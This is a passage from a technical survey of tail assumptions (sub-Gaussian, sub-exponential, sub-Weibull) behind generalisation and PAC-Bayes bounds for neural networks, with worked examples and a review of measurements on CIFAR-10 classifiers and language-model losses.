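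√(2 × 15,625 × 4.605/10,000) ≈ 3.8

even if D is zero. A classifier that gives both classes probability ½ has a loss of only 0.69. Bringing the margin down to 0.1 would take about 14 million examples, and a fourth layer of norm 5 would multiply that number by 25. For squared error the constants are worse still, with b at least 62,500 and ν² at least 7.8 billion.

The product can greatly overstate the Lipschitz constant when the layers stretch different directions. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 5 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 5. Both layers have norm 5, so the product is 25, but together they multiply each coordinate by 0.5. The product is therefore 50 times too large, and the proxy, which scales with its square, is 2,500 times too large.

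### Langevin training

Futami and Fujisawa (2023), in *Time-Independent Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD*, aim to prove, instead of assuming, that the loss is sub-exponential under stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds normal noise to the weights at every step. They start from normally distributed weights and require two properties, with the same constants for every data point z:

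- **Smoothness.** The gradient in the weights changes by at most M‖w − w′‖ between w and w′.
- **Dissipativity.** w·∇ℓ(w, z) ≥ m‖w‖² − q for some positive m and q. Far from zero, the gradient steps therefore pull the weights back.

Smoothness limits the loss to quadratic growth in ‖w‖. Dissipativity keeps the noisy weights from drifting away, so ‖w‖ has a sub-Gaussian tail after any number of steps. A quadratic function of a sub-Gaussian variable is sub-exponential, so the loss is too. The expected generalisation gap is then at most a quantity that shrinks like 1/√n and does not grow with the number of training steps.

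The theorem requires one more assumption. The loss ℓ(w, z) = ‖w‖²/2 + e^z, with z standard normal, has both properties because e^z does not affect the gradient in w, but it is not sub-exponential because e^z is lognormal. The proof uses sup_z inf_w ℓ(w, z), which can be infinite. Assuming that |ℓ(0, z)| is bounded uniformly in z repairs the argument.

With that repair, the loss of any fixed w is bounded over the data, since the quadratic limits are the same for every z, so the exponential tail comes entirely from the random weights. The theorem therefore assumes that there are no rare data points with enormous losses.

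The constants are also loose. They grow in proportion to the number of parameters, and Futami and Fujisawa acknowledge that this estimate is rough. Their appendix also states the scale parameter as the reciprocal of the value that the proof gives.

Futami and Fujisawa argue that dissipativity is widespread. Logistic regression is a counterexample to their claim that all convex losses have it, because its gradient is bounded and w·∇ℓ can't grow like ‖w‖². Their argument is stronger for weight decay, which adds a penalty of a‖w‖²/2 to the loss. For a ReLU network with D layers and no biases, w·∇f = D·f wherever the gradient exists. With squared error and the penalty, w·∇ℓ is therefore at least a‖w‖² − Dy²/2, which gives dissipativity if the labels are bounded.

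Smoothness is the harder requirement. ReLU networks fail it because their gradients jump, but a smooth activation is not enough. For example, in a two-layer linear network that predicts the logit a₁a₂x, the second derivative of the log-loss with respect to a₁ is a₂²x²/4 at a₁ = 0, which grows without limit as a₂ grows. Weight decay adds only a constant to this derivative. Under squared error, the loss grows like the fourth power of the weights. The theorem therefore doesn't cover standard multi-layer networks with unrestricted weights. It does cover training only the last layer of an otherwise frozen network, given bounded features, bounded labels and weight decay.

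### Sub-Gaussian inputs for transformers

A transformer mixes its input vectors, called tokens, by self-attention, and self-attention is not Lipschitz over all inputs. Suppose the tokens are two numbers x₁ and x₂, and the output for the first token is their average with weights proportional to exp(x₁x₁) and exp(x₁x₂). At x₁ = 0, the derivative of this output with respect to x₁ is ½ + x₂²/4, which grows without bound as |x₂| increases.

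Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, therefore use an assumption on the size of the input. For an input X with T tokens of dimension d, they assume

P(‖X‖ ≥ t) ≤ (T + d)·exp(−t²/(2v²))

where ‖X‖ is the root of the sum of all squared entries and v is a constant of the data. They shrink every input longer than some threshold to that length, and then apply a bound for bounded inputs. Since long inputs are exponentially rare, the threshold only has to grow like v√(log n).

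In the multi-layer model of Li and colleagues, the tail of the loss doesn't depend on the inputs being bounded. A normalisation step keeps each output vector at length 1 or less, and the prediction is the product of one such vector with a readout vector of length at most B, so it lies between −B and B for any input. A two-class log-loss is then sub-Gaussian with ν² = B²/4. Li and colleagues need bounded inputs to limit how much the predictions change with the weights, and so how many weight settings a covering net must contain.

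That calculation multiplies the layers' norms together. If the three limits on each layer's matrices are all 5, each layer contributes a factor of 525. The limit on the logarithm of the net's size then includes the square of the product, which is about 76 billion for two layers.

Li and colleagues state that the excess risk shrinks almost like 1/n, but their sub-Gaussian results rely on an error to get this rate. Their lemma bounds the logarithm of the net's size by a constant over ε², where ε is the net's spacing, but in the theorem they take the logarithm of that bound again. Without the extra logarithm, the excess risk bound is a constant over nε² plus a multiple of ε, which at best shrinks like n^(−1/3), up to logarithmic factors. Their bounds based on the ranks of the weight matrices don't have this error, and the same truncation could be combined with them.

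### Tail conditions on gradients and Hessians

Bounding the gap at every parameter setting doesn't show whether training can find a good setting, because a small error in the risk can create many local minima. For example, the function θ²/2 has one minimum. Adding 0.001·sin(1000θ) changes its value by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 1, which creates about 300 local minima between −1 and 1.

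Mei, Bai and Montanari, in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Nonconvex Losses* (2018), therefore put tail conditions on the derivatives of the loss. They assume that, for every θ in a ball and in every direction, the gradient is sub-Gaussian and the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) is sub-exponential. They also limit how fast the Hessian changes with θ.

For a single unit that predicts φ(θ·x), the squared error has a sub-Gaussian gradient and a sub-exponential Hessian if the inputs are sub-Gaussian, the labels are bounded, and φ is smooth with bounded values and derivatives. The gradient is then a bounded factor times x, and each entry of the Hessian is a bounded factor times a product of two entries of x. In ordinary linear regression, the gradient is only sub-exponential, because it is the error times x and both factors are unbounded.

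When the sample size n exceeds a constant times p log p, where p is the number of parameters, the empirical gradient and Hessian differ from their population versions by order √(p log n/n) everywhere in the ball. The weaker assumption on the Hessian is enough because these deviations are small enough to stay in the first regime of the sub-exponential bound, where the scale parameter has no effect.

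If every stationary point of the population risk is also non-degenerate (the Hessian there has no eigenvalue near zero), then the stationary points of the empirical risk match those of the population risk one to one. So if the population risk has a single minimum, the empirical risk also has a single minimum, close to it. Mei and colleagues apply this to non-convex binary classification, robust regression and a mixture of normal distributions.

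The gradient result also limits the generalisation gap, because the gap can't change between two parameter settings by more than the distance between them times the largest error in the gradient. The loss therefore needs to satisfy a tail condition at only one reference setting, such as θ = 0.

Neural networks usually violate both requirements. A network with a million parameters would need well over ten million examples. In a ReLU network, scaling up a unit's incoming weights and bias and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged, so stationary points with active units lie on continuous curves of stationary points and are degenerate. A review published by NeurIPS (2019) describes a later result that allows degenerate saddle points.

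### Provable cases

The table lists the cases with a proof. Constants are for one fixed parameter setting unless the row says otherwise.

| Loss | Data | Restriction on parameters | Tail class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss between 0 and C | Any | None | Sub-Gaussian, ν² = C²/4 |
| Squared error, linear model | Normal inputs and noise | None for one w; a ball for common constants | Sub-exponential, ν² = 4s⁴, b = 4s² |
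| Two-class log-loss, network | Standard normal inputs around each class mean | Lipschitz constant at most L | Sub-Gaussian, ν² = L² + D²/4 |
| Squared error, network | Standard normal inputs, normal noise, L₀-Lipschitz target | Lipschitz constant at most L, mean error zero | Sub-exponential, ν² = 32τ⁴, b = 4τ² |
| Two-class log-loss, transformer with normalised output | Any | Readout vector of length at most B | Sub-Gaussian, ν² = B²/4 |
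| Training loss under Langevin dynamics | Same smoothness and dissipativity constants for every data point; bounded loss at w = 0 | None, but the loss grows at most quadratically in w | Sub-exponential over weights and data jointly |
| Squared error, one smooth bounded unit | Sub-Gaussian inputs, bounded labels | None for the tails; a ball for uniform convergence | Gradient sub-Gaussian, Hessian sub-exponential |

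## When is the condition false or uninformative for neural networks?

Most neural network inputs are bounded. A stored pixel has a brightness between 0 and 255, and a language model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum text length has only finitely many possible inputs. If the weights are fixed and finite and the labels are bounded too, any continuous loss has a largest value C. The loss is then sub-Gaussian with ν² = C²/4, and therefore sub-exponential, whatever the architecture. This result has no practical use unless C is known.

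Li and colleagues remark that the assumption of bounded inputs often fails in practice because inputs such as image patches typically follow unbounded continuous distributions. Stored images, however, are bounded, so whether the condition is false or merely uninformative can depend on how the analyst models the data. For example, if the errors in train delay forecasts are modelled as lognormal, the squared error has no MGF. If the analyst also assumes that no forecast is off by more than a week, the same loss becomes sub-exponential, but with C at about 100 million.

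Masegosa and Ortega treat a network stored on a computer with p 32-bit weights as one of 2^(32p) possible settings. If the loss is bounded for each setting, one pair of sub-exponential constants works for all of them, but ν² can be huge. The largest 32-bit floating-point number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Suppose a network predicts the logit w₂w₁x, where x = ±1 and a fair coin flip decides each label. With both weights at that maximum, the variance of the log-loss is about 3 × 10¹⁵³, so ν² must be at least that large.

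### Scaling every layer

If the weights can be any real numbers, no finite pair of sub-exponential constants works for all of them. Multiplying the input of a ReLU unit by a positive number a multiplies its output by a, so in a ReLU network with d layers and no biases, scaling every layer's weights by a multiplies the logits by a^d. This changes the log-loss but not the predicted classes. On a misclassified point whose logit was wrong by m before scaling, the loss becomes log(1 + exp(a^d·m)), which is more than a^d·m. The loss on correctly classified points goes to zero as a grows.

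Suppose a three-layer network misclassifies 5% of points, each by a logit of 1, and gets the others right by a logit of 4:

| Scaling of each layer | Error rate | Mean log-loss | Variance of the log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| 2 | 5% | 0.40 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 5% | 50 | 47,500 |

The variance grows like a^(2d), so ν² must grow at least as fast, whatever b is. The one-sided proxy for the lower tail can't be below the variance either.

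Scaling the weights by a and the bias of layer k by a^k has the same effect in a network with biases. In any classifier with a linear final layer, including transformers, scaling that layer alone is enough.

### Norm growth during training

Training can push the weights in this direction. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied logistic regression on data that some linear classifier w* separates perfectly. A small step in the direction of w* improves the logit of every training point, so the gradient is never zero and the log-loss has no minimum at any finite w. Gradient descent with a small enough step size still drives the gradient towards zero, which is possible only if the weights grow without limit.

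"The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data" proves that after t steps the weights are approximately ŵ·log t, where ŵ points in the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. The training loss falls like 1/t. If ŵ misclassifies a validation point, the loss on that point grows like log t.

They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the weight norm rose from 13.6 to 27.5 and the validation loss from 0.52 to 1.18, while the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. If misclassified images account for nearly all of the loss, the average loss per error rose from about 4 to about 13.

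In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to deep networks, including ones with residual connections. They assume that multiplying all weights by a factor *a* multiplies the output by roughly *a*^M, and that the training loss has already fallen below a threshold. Under the exponential loss, the weight norm then grows like (log t)^(1/M). This growth is slower for deeper networks, but the logits still grow like log t because they scale like the M-th power of the norm.

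Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, proved that the norm also diverges under Adam and Muon, two optimisers used to train large language models. Their theorems assume that the direction of the weights converges and that the network in the limit classifies every training point correctly. Ordinary ReLU networks are not smooth enough for these results, but networks with squared ReLU units are.

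These results have two limits. The logits grow only like log t, so doubling them requires squaring the number of training steps, and any real training run ends with finite weights. The results also require a network that fits every training example. If the same input occurs with two different labels, as when the same phrase in text is followed by different words, no weights can bring the loss to zero, and the results no longer imply that the weights diverge.

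In regression, the norm can grow with the sample size n. In *Near-Interpolators*, Wang, Sonthalia and Hu (2024) studied linear regressors whose training error is below the noise level. If the variance of the inputs in their i-th principal direction falls like i^(−α), with α > 1, the expected squared norm of such a regressor grows at least like n^α. For α = 2, a hundred times as much data multiplies the norm by at least about 100, so a bound proportional to the norm divided by √n would become at least about ten times larger.

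The trained regressor's loss may still have small sub-exponential constants when the weight norm is large. If the inputs are normally distributed, these constants depend on the variance of the error, not directly on the norm, and large weights in directions where the inputs barely vary add little to the error. Norm growth is mainly a problem for bounds that must hold for every weight vector of the same norm.

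### Weight decay

The usual reply is that engineers don't let the weights grow freely. On a closed, bounded set of parameters, with bounded data, a continuous loss has a common ceiling and therefore common constants. Weight decay with a penalty of c‖θ‖²/2 supplies such a set. With all weights at zero, a two-class network has a log-loss of log 2 and no penalty. Any θ that does at least as well on the penalised loss must satisfy

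‖θ‖² ≤ 2·log 2/c

whatever the sample was. For Adam with weight decay, Gronich and Vardi cite a result by Xie and Li (2024) that the training path can settle only at points satisfying the optimality conditions for minimising the loss under a limit on the largest weight.

This makes the condition true but uninformative. With c = 0.0005, the norm is at most about 53. In a three-layer ReLU network without biases, the product of the layers' spectral norms can be as large as 28,100. For inputs of length at most 1, the log-loss lies between 0 and about 28,100, and ν² = C²/4 is about 200 million. On 10,000 fresh examples with δ = 0.01, Hoeffding's margin is 426, while a predictor that gives both classes probability ½ has a log-loss of only 0.69.

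The norm is also a poor guide to the constants of a particular network. In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Masegosa and Ortega, weight decay reduced a trained network's norm from 304 to 200, and weight decay with random cropping reduced it to 130. The untrained network had a norm of 593, yet its loss was close to log 10 on every image. Finding out how much smaller the constants of trained networks are than such worst-case limits requires measurement.

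### One layer and two layers under a normal prior

Some PAC-Bayes bounds contain an average over the prior. For squared error and normal data, adding one layer can make this average infinite. Let the input x be standard normal, and let the correct value be normal noise with variance σ², independent of x. For a linear model that predicts wx, the prediction error has variance s² = w² + σ². As in the linear regression example, the quantity to average for one data point is exp(λs²)/√(1 + 2λs²). With a standard normal prior on w, the average is finite for λ below ½.

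If the model instead predicts w₂w₁x, with independent standard normal priors on both weights, it can represent the same functions as before, and s² becomes w₁²w₂² + σ².

1. Fix w₁ and average over w₂. The prior density of w₂ contributes exp(−w₂²/2), so the integrand contains exp((λw₁² − ½)w₂²).
2. If w₁² is above 1/(2λ), this factor grows exponentially in w₂². The square root in the denominator grows only in proportion to |w₂|, so the integral is infinite.
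3. A normal variable exceeds any threshold with positive probability. The average over both weights is therefore infinite for every λ > 0.

With n data points the denominator becomes (1 + 2λs²)^(n/2), which still can't offset the exponential. The linear-regression calculation of Germain and colleagues therefore does not extend to this two-layer model, however small λ is.

The failure comes from weights that no training run would reach. If the prior standard deviation is 0.1 and λ = 1, step 2 requires |w₁| above 7.07, which is more than 70 standard deviations. The probability of this under the prior is about 10^(−1,088). Cutting the prior off at 10 standard deviations keeps s² below 1 + σ² and makes the average finite. If the posterior stays inside the same limits, the KL divergence does not increase.

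A bound that does not average over the prior also avoids the problem. One example is the PAC-Bayes-Chernoff bound with E[ℓ²] as the one-sided variance proxy. E[ℓ²] = 3s⁴ is a polynomial in the weights, so its average over a normal posterior is finite at any depth. Suppose the true weight and σ² are both 1, and the posterior centres both weights on 1 with standard deviation 0.1. The average proxy is then 3.12 for the two-layer model, compared with 3.06 for the one-layer model.

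### Sub-Weibull tails

The effect of further layers is easiest to describe with a family of distributions that includes the sub-Gaussian and sub-exponential ones. Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-Weibull distributions*, call a variable X sub-Weibull with tail parameter q if, for some K,

P(|X| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−(t/K)^(1/q)) for every t ≥ 0

The sub-Weibull tail parameter q is ½ for sub-Gaussian variables and 1 for sub-exponential ones, and a larger q allows a heavier tail. A variable X is sub-Weibull with parameter q exactly when the m-th root of its m-th absolute moment grows no faster than m^q. If it grows exactly that fast, no smaller q is valid, and if q is also above 1, the MGF of |X| is infinite at every positive λ. Multiplying two sub-Weibull variables adds their tail parameters, so squaring a variable doubles its parameter.

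*Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level* (Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to networks with independent normal weights and ReLU-like activations. For a fixed input, a unit in layer k has tail parameter k/2, and no smaller value works. The proof goes layer by layer. First-layer units are normal before the activation because they are weighted sums of fixed inputs. Each later layer multiplies the previous one by new normal weights, which adds ½ to the tail parameter. Summing over many units doesn't make the tail lighter, because powers of the units in a layer never have negative covariance.

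The output of a network with d layers of weights therefore has parameter d/2. Squared error grows like the square of the output, so its parameter is d, and the prior average of its exponential is infinite for networks with two or more layers. Log-loss grows only in proportion to the logit, so its parameter is d/2, and the corresponding average is infinite for three or more layers.

Bounded activations such as tanh avoid this. The hidden units are then bounded, so the output is a sum of bounded numbers with normally distributed weights, and squared error has parameter 1 at any depth. Layer normalisation also bounds the units, before any learned rescaling. It subtracts the mean of a layer's units and divides by their standard deviation, so with H units no normalised value can exceed √(H − 1) in size. The remark in the 2018 paper that normalisation has no influence on the tail is true of division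 by a fixed number, but not of layer normalisation.

Vladimirova, Arbel and Girard (2021), in *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property*, described the tails of these distributions more precisely and confirmed that they become heavier with depth. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, derived the exact density of the output and found that more depth makes it more heavy-tailed, while more width makes it more like a normal distribution. For a fixed input, *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) bounds the distance from the normal distribution by a constant times √(1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L), where n₁ to n_L are the widths of the hidden layers, so making every layer four times as wide halves the bound.

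A network can be close to normal in this sense and still have an infinite MGF. One example is a two-layer linear network with 1,000 hidden units, standard normal weights and an output divided by √1,000. The MGF of its squared error under the prior is infinite at λ = 0.1 because of first-layer weights whose mean square is above 5. Such weights have probability below 10^(−519), which is far too small to affect the distance from a normal distribution.

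All these tails come from random weights. Once the weights are fixed, the tail of the loss depends on the data.

### Heavy-tailed data

For a fixed model, squaring the error can also make the condition false. Suppose the network's forecasting errors have a Laplace distribution with density ½·exp(−|r|). The errors are sub-exponential, but the squared error exceeds t with probability exp(−√t), so it has tail parameter 2 and its MGF is infinite for every λ > 0. The squared error is sub-exponential only if the error is sub-Gaussian.

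Student-t noise is worse. With k degrees of freedom, the probability of an error larger than t falls only like t^(−k), so not even the absolute error has an MGF:

| Distribution of the error | Absolute error | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Sub-Gaussian | Sub-exponential |
| Laplace | Sub-exponential | No MGF, all moments finite |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | No MGF, finite variance | No MGF, finite variance |
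| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | No MGF, finite variance | No MGF, infinite variance |

In the last row, the squared error has a finite mean, so the population risk exists, but the one-sided bound based on the second moment fails as well. Other bounds cover such losses under weaker moment conditions.

The condition can also fail in classification. If the inputs have Student-t tails in a direction that affects the logit, and the model misclassifies some of the extreme inputs, its log-loss grows in proportion to their size and has no MGF.

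A different loss can restore the condition. With Student-t noise, an analyst could replace squared error with the negative log of the Student-t density. Up to a constant, this loss is ((k + 1)/2)·log(1 + r²/k), which grows only logarithmically in the error r. Its MGF is finite for λ below k/(k + 1), so the loss is sub-exponential. But the bound then applies to this loss instead of squared error, and this loss is only a little larger for a forecast that is off by a week than for one that is off by a day.

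### Why a sample cannot certify the tail

An analyst chooses the prior and so can calculate its tail, but cannot do the same for the data distribution. The argument behind Bahadur and Savage's 1956 theorem also rules out a reliable test of the data distribution's tail.

Suppose a test uses 10,000 points to decide whether a loss is sub-exponential with ν² = b = 4. Now suppose a loss that satisfies this condition is replaced by one million with probability 10^(−8). A sample contains such a value with probability at most 0.0001, so the test must accept the new loss almost as often as the old one. But the new loss has a variance of about 10,000, so ν² = 4 is too small by a factor of about 2,500. If the replacement value were instead drawn from a Pareto distribution, whose tail decays polynomially, the MGF would be infinite at every positive argument.

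A sample also cannot establish that a loss has no MGF, because any heavy-tailed loss becomes bounded, and therefore sub-exponential, if it is cut off far above anything the sample is likely to contain.

A sample can provide evidence against particular constants. With ν² = b = 4, the Chernoff bound implies that a loss at least 100 above the mean has probability at most 1.6 × 10^(−11). Finding such a loss among 10,000 points would be strong evidence that the constants are too small, but finding none is only weak evidence that they are large enough.

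Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues propose a way to estimate the tail parameter and apply it to simulated units of a Bayesian neural network, where the theorem already gives the parameter and one can simulate as many networks as necessary. For real losses, such an estimate has to assume that the tail beyond the largest observation continues the pattern seen in the sample.

### Dependent data

The bounds can fail even if every loss satisfies the condition, because they also require independent data points. The Chernoff argument uses independence to replace the mean of a product of n exponentials with the product of their means. Germain and colleagues use the same step even for bounded losses. Journeys on the same day are not independent because they share the weather, and tokens in the same text are not independent because they share a topic and an author.

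Suppose a language model's per-token loss has ν² = b = 4, and the sample consists of 1,000 independent documents of 1,000 tokens each. Treating the million tokens as independent gives a margin of 0.0061 at δ = 0.01. But if all tokens in a document had the same loss, the sample would contain only 1,000 independent losses, and the margin would be 0.19.

The larger margin is valid for any dependence between tokens in the same document. By Jensen's inequality, exp(λ × the average loss of a document) is at most the average of exp(λ × the loss) over its tokens. The average loss of a document is therefore sub-exponential with the same constants as the loss of a single token, and the usual bound applies with n equal to the number of documents. The documents still have to be independent, and copies and near-copies of the same web page are not.

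Conditioning on the preceding text keeps n equal to the number of tokens. If each token's loss satisfies the condition given everything before it, taking expectations one token at a time, starting from the last, gives the same exponent as for independent points. For a model fixed in advance, this bounds the difference between the average loss and the average of the expected losses in the sample's contexts. It does not bound the loss on other documents.

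## What do measurements on trained networks show?

Worst-case limits on the weights can put ν² in the hundreds of millions even for a small network, but measured values are far smaller. Masegosa and Ortega, and Casado and colleagues, studied a small Inception network, a convolutional image classifier with 1.8 million parameters, on CIFAR-10. They trained several versions, stopping each when its training loss fell below 0.005 or after 30,000 steps. One version learned from randomly shuffled labels, so it could only memorise.

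### The CGF on held-out images

Both teams estimated J(λ), the logarithm of E[exp(λ(L(θ) − ℓ(θ, z)))], by replacing the expectations with averages over M images that the network had not trained on:

Ĵ(λ) = log( (1/M)·Σ exp(−λℓᵢ) ) + (λ/M)·Σ ℓᵢ

Under log-loss, exp(−λℓ) is the network's probability for the correct class, raised to the power λ, so one pass over the images gives the estimate for every λ. Casado and colleagues used the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set and also reported the variance of the loss. The last two columns below follow from their figures. The margin is the one-sided second-moment bound, √(2E[ℓ²] log(1/δ)/n), for 10,000 fresh images and δ = 0.01.

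| Network | Test accuracy | Test log-loss | Variance | E[ℓ²] | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.3% | 0.65 | 3.58 | 4.0 | 0.061 |
| L2 regularisation | 86.6% | 0.49 | 2.21 | 2.5 | 0.048 |
| Random labels | 10.1% | 5.52 | 12.6 | 43 | 0.20 |
| All weights zero | 10.0% | 2.30 | 0 | 5.3 | 0.070 |

If these second moments are right, the standard network's true risk is at most 0.71 with 99% confidence.

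In the last row, all weights are zero, so the loss is log 10 on every image and the sample average equals the expected loss. The margin of 0.070 therefore comes entirely from the squared mean in E[ℓ²].

The variance of the standard network's loss comes from its mistakes. If misclassified images account for all of the loss, the average loss per mistake is about 4.2, and roughly two thirds of the variance reflects whether the network misclassifies an image. The rest reflects how confident it is in its wrong answers. The network trained on random labels has almost the same weight norm as the standard one (311 against 304), but its variance is 3.5 times as large.

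Masegosa and Ortega also drew many samples of 50 test images and plotted the average loss of each. For an untrained network, the averages stayed between about 2.28 and 2.32. For the standard network, they spread widely around 0.65, consistent with the expected standard deviation of √(3.58/50), or about 0.27.

Casado and colleagues then tested their assumption that J(λ) is at most Cλ²g/2, where g is the mean squared gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They plotted J(λ) divided by λ²g/2 for the three trained networks. As λ goes to zero, this ratio approaches the variance divided by g, which is 0.0043 for the standard and L2-regularised networks and 0.0031 for the network with random labels. The ratio decreased as λ grew, so C = 0.005 was enough for all three. Casado and colleagues acknowledge that three networks are little evidence for a claim about every setting of 1.8 million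 parameters.

It follows from the same plot that J(λ) divided by λ²/2 also starts at the variance and decreases, since g doesn't depend on λ. The variance itself is therefore a valid one-sided proxy on the test images, and using it lowers the standard network's margin from 0.061 to 0.057.

### Small constants and a large training gap

None of this explains why the network does well on new images after training. The standard network's loss on its 50,000 training images was close to zero, so the generalisation gap was about 0.65. The fixed-model margin for 50,000 images is 0.027, which is 24 times too small because the parameters were fitted to those images.

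For a bound of the form √(2E[ℓ²]K/n) to cover a gap of 0.65, K must be at least 2,600. Counting every setting of 1.8 million 32-bit parameters gives a K of about 40 million, which makes the bound 80. The tail constants for this network are small, but the bound is useless because K, which accounts for the search over parameters, is so large.

Masegosa and Ortega describe their bound as perfectly tight for networks that fit the training data. The bound replaces the square root with the exact inverse of the Cramér transform, evaluated at K/n, which is about 800 here. That inverse never exceeds L(θ), and at such a large argument it is practically equal to L(θ) minus the smallest possible loss. Evaluating the bound therefore requires knowing L(θ), the risk it is meant to bound.

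An estimate from held-out data has the same problem. With M = 10,000, the estimated inverse stops growing once its argument reaches log M, about 9.2, and then equals the average held-out loss minus the smallest loss on any held-out example. The estimated curves are still useful for comparing networks, which is how Masegosa and Ortega mainly use them. In one comparison, a network trained on shifted and rotated images had almost the same curve on original and transformed test images.

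### What a sample CGF can miss

Masegosa and Ortega warn that the estimator is biased. The logarithm of a sample mean is, on average, below the logarithm of the true mean, so using too few images tends to underestimate J(λ). With 10,000 images the bias hardly matters. It is below 0.0001 for the standard network and λ up to 0.5.

Rare images are a bigger concern, for the same reason as the landslides. If one image in a million had a log-loss of 2,000, most test sets would contain no such image, but E[ℓ²] would double and the margin would rise to 0.086. For a loss that large, the network would have to score a wrong class about 2,000 higher than the right one, whereas its average log-loss on a mistake is about 4.2. Such a gap seems unlikely for ordinary photographs.

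The plotted curves also give no information about the upper tail, because J(λ) is finite for any non-negative loss with a finite mean, sub-exponential or not. Could one estimate the upper-tail CGF from the same images? The formula is easy to evaluate with the sign of λ reversed, and the answer is always finite, because a sample contains only finitely many losses. If the largest of M losses is m, then

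λm − log M ≤ log( (1/M)·Σ exp(λℓᵢ) ) ≤ λm

For large λ, the estimated log-MGF is therefore close to a straight line whose slope is the largest observed loss. For example, if the loss is the square of a Gaussian error with variance 1, its MGF is infinite for λ ≥ ½. The largest of 10,000 such losses is typically around 15, so the estimate at λ = 1 is between about 6 and 15, although the true value is infinite.

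The sample estimate of the MGF becomes unreliable at values of λ well below the point where the true MGF becomes infinite, because the variance of exp(λℓ) depends on the MGF at 2λ. For squared Gaussian error, the MGF is √2 at λ = ¼ but infinite at λ = ½, so the sample average of exp(ℓ/4) has an infinite standard error. For the pair ν² = 4 and b = 4, λ = ¼ is the end of the range.

### Averages over random weights

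Other experiments estimate an average over a prior, which includes many untrained networks. *On the generalization of bayesian deep nets for multi-class classification* considers the logarithm of the mean of exp(t(L(w) − L̂(w))), where t = nλ, the weights w come from a normal prior, and the sample is also random. On MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, direct estimates worked only up to t = 25 for multilayer networks and t = 5 for a linear model. Standard bounds need t to be at least √n, which is about 245 here.

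The paper therefore computed an upper limit from input gradients, roughly the logarithm of the prior average of exp(c·t²g(w)/n) for some constant c. It plotted this limit against t and matched it to a sub-gamma curve. The scale parameter was 10⁻⁵ (0.6 per data point) for networks with two to five layers and 10⁻⁴ (6 per data point) for the linear model.

The fits describe the shape of the curve more than its height. For the linear model, the stated variance factor of 1 would give about 30,000 at t = √n, but the computed values in the paper's table range from 0.0002 to 15. For the multilayer networks, the fits use different scaling factors, so they don't provide a variance proxy usable in a bound.

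The multilayer fits have a deeper problem. With a normal prior and two or more layers, the prior average of exp(c·t²g(w)/n) is infinite, as in the two-layer example with squared error, so no sub-gamma curve can bound it. Very large weights make the average infinite because scaling all the weights of a d-layer ReLU network by a makes g grow like a^(2d), while the logarithm of the prior density falls only like a².

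The computed values are finite because they average over a limited number of sampled networks, none of which has large enough weights. Even so, for the two-layer network at t = n, the table lists 0.54 at a prior variance of 0.05 and infinity at 0.1.

Gat, Adi and colleagues (2022) refined this approach in *On the Importance of Gradient Norm in PAC-Bayesian Bounds*. They report values of the prior-averaged term, mostly below 0.04, but no sub-gamma constants. They also report that the term is smallest near t = n. This can't be true of the term as they define it, because it is convex in t with zero slope at t = 0 and so never decreases as t increases from 0.

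One paper assumes that every class has the same average of exp(−αℓ). To check this, it compares the loss across classes for ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and reports a standard deviation of at most 0.022 around a mean of 4.605. But that mean is log 100, the loss from giving 100 classes equal probability, so the networks measured seem to have been untrained.

Zhang and colleagues estimated a constant K for λ between 0.5 and 10. K limits the moment generating function of L(w) − ℓ(w, z), averaged over the prior, to at most exp(λ²K). Their prior is centred on the network's random initial weights, and their algorithm draws ten networks from it. Ten draws will miss a region that holds 1% of the prior's probability about 90% of the time. When the prior is narrow, the estimate describes networks close to the untrained one, whose loss barely varies from example to example.

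For a nine-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, minimising the bound that uses K gave a test accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 78.5% for a sub-Gaussian bound and 78.4% for a bound based on a general condition on the cumulant generating function (CGF). The sub-Gaussian bound was 5.17 and the CGF bound was 5.08, both more than twice the untrained network's loss of 2.30.

However, K has the same flaw as a certificate as the joint condition of Germain and colleagues, because it limits a prior average for only one data point. Suppose the prior gives 99.9% of its weight to models with constant loss and 0.1% to a model that is wrong on half of all points. Then K is 0.00013 for λ between 0.5 and 1. If the posterior puts all its weight on the second model, KL(ρ, π) is 6.9. With n = 10,000, λ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the theorem limits the gap to 0.0024. The gap has a standard deviation of 0.005, so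 the gap exceeds that limit in about 32% of samples instead of at most 1%.

### Language models

There is little direct evidence on the tails of language-model losses. Several 2026 works examine large losses or related quantities, but none estimates ν² and b for the loss per token.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) comes closest to testing the assumption. It scores completions from Llama and Mistral models by their token log-loss and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the highest scores. The distribution's shape parameter is positive for polynomial tails, zero for exponential tails and negative for tails with an upper limit. The fit was poor. The completions with the highest loss were mostly code, boilerplate and page templates, so the tail mixed several kinds of text. For Mistral-Nemo, the 99.9th-percentile score was 5.59.

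A mixture like this can make a sub-exponential loss look heavy-tailed. Suppose 99% of texts have exponentially distributed losses with mean 1, and the other 1% have exponentially distributed losses with mean 4. The first group contributes most of the tail probability up to a loss of about 6, after which the second group does. The tail decays more slowly around this crossover, and someone fitting it could mistake this for polynomial decay. The loss is still sub-exponential, because its MGF is finite for every λ below ¼.

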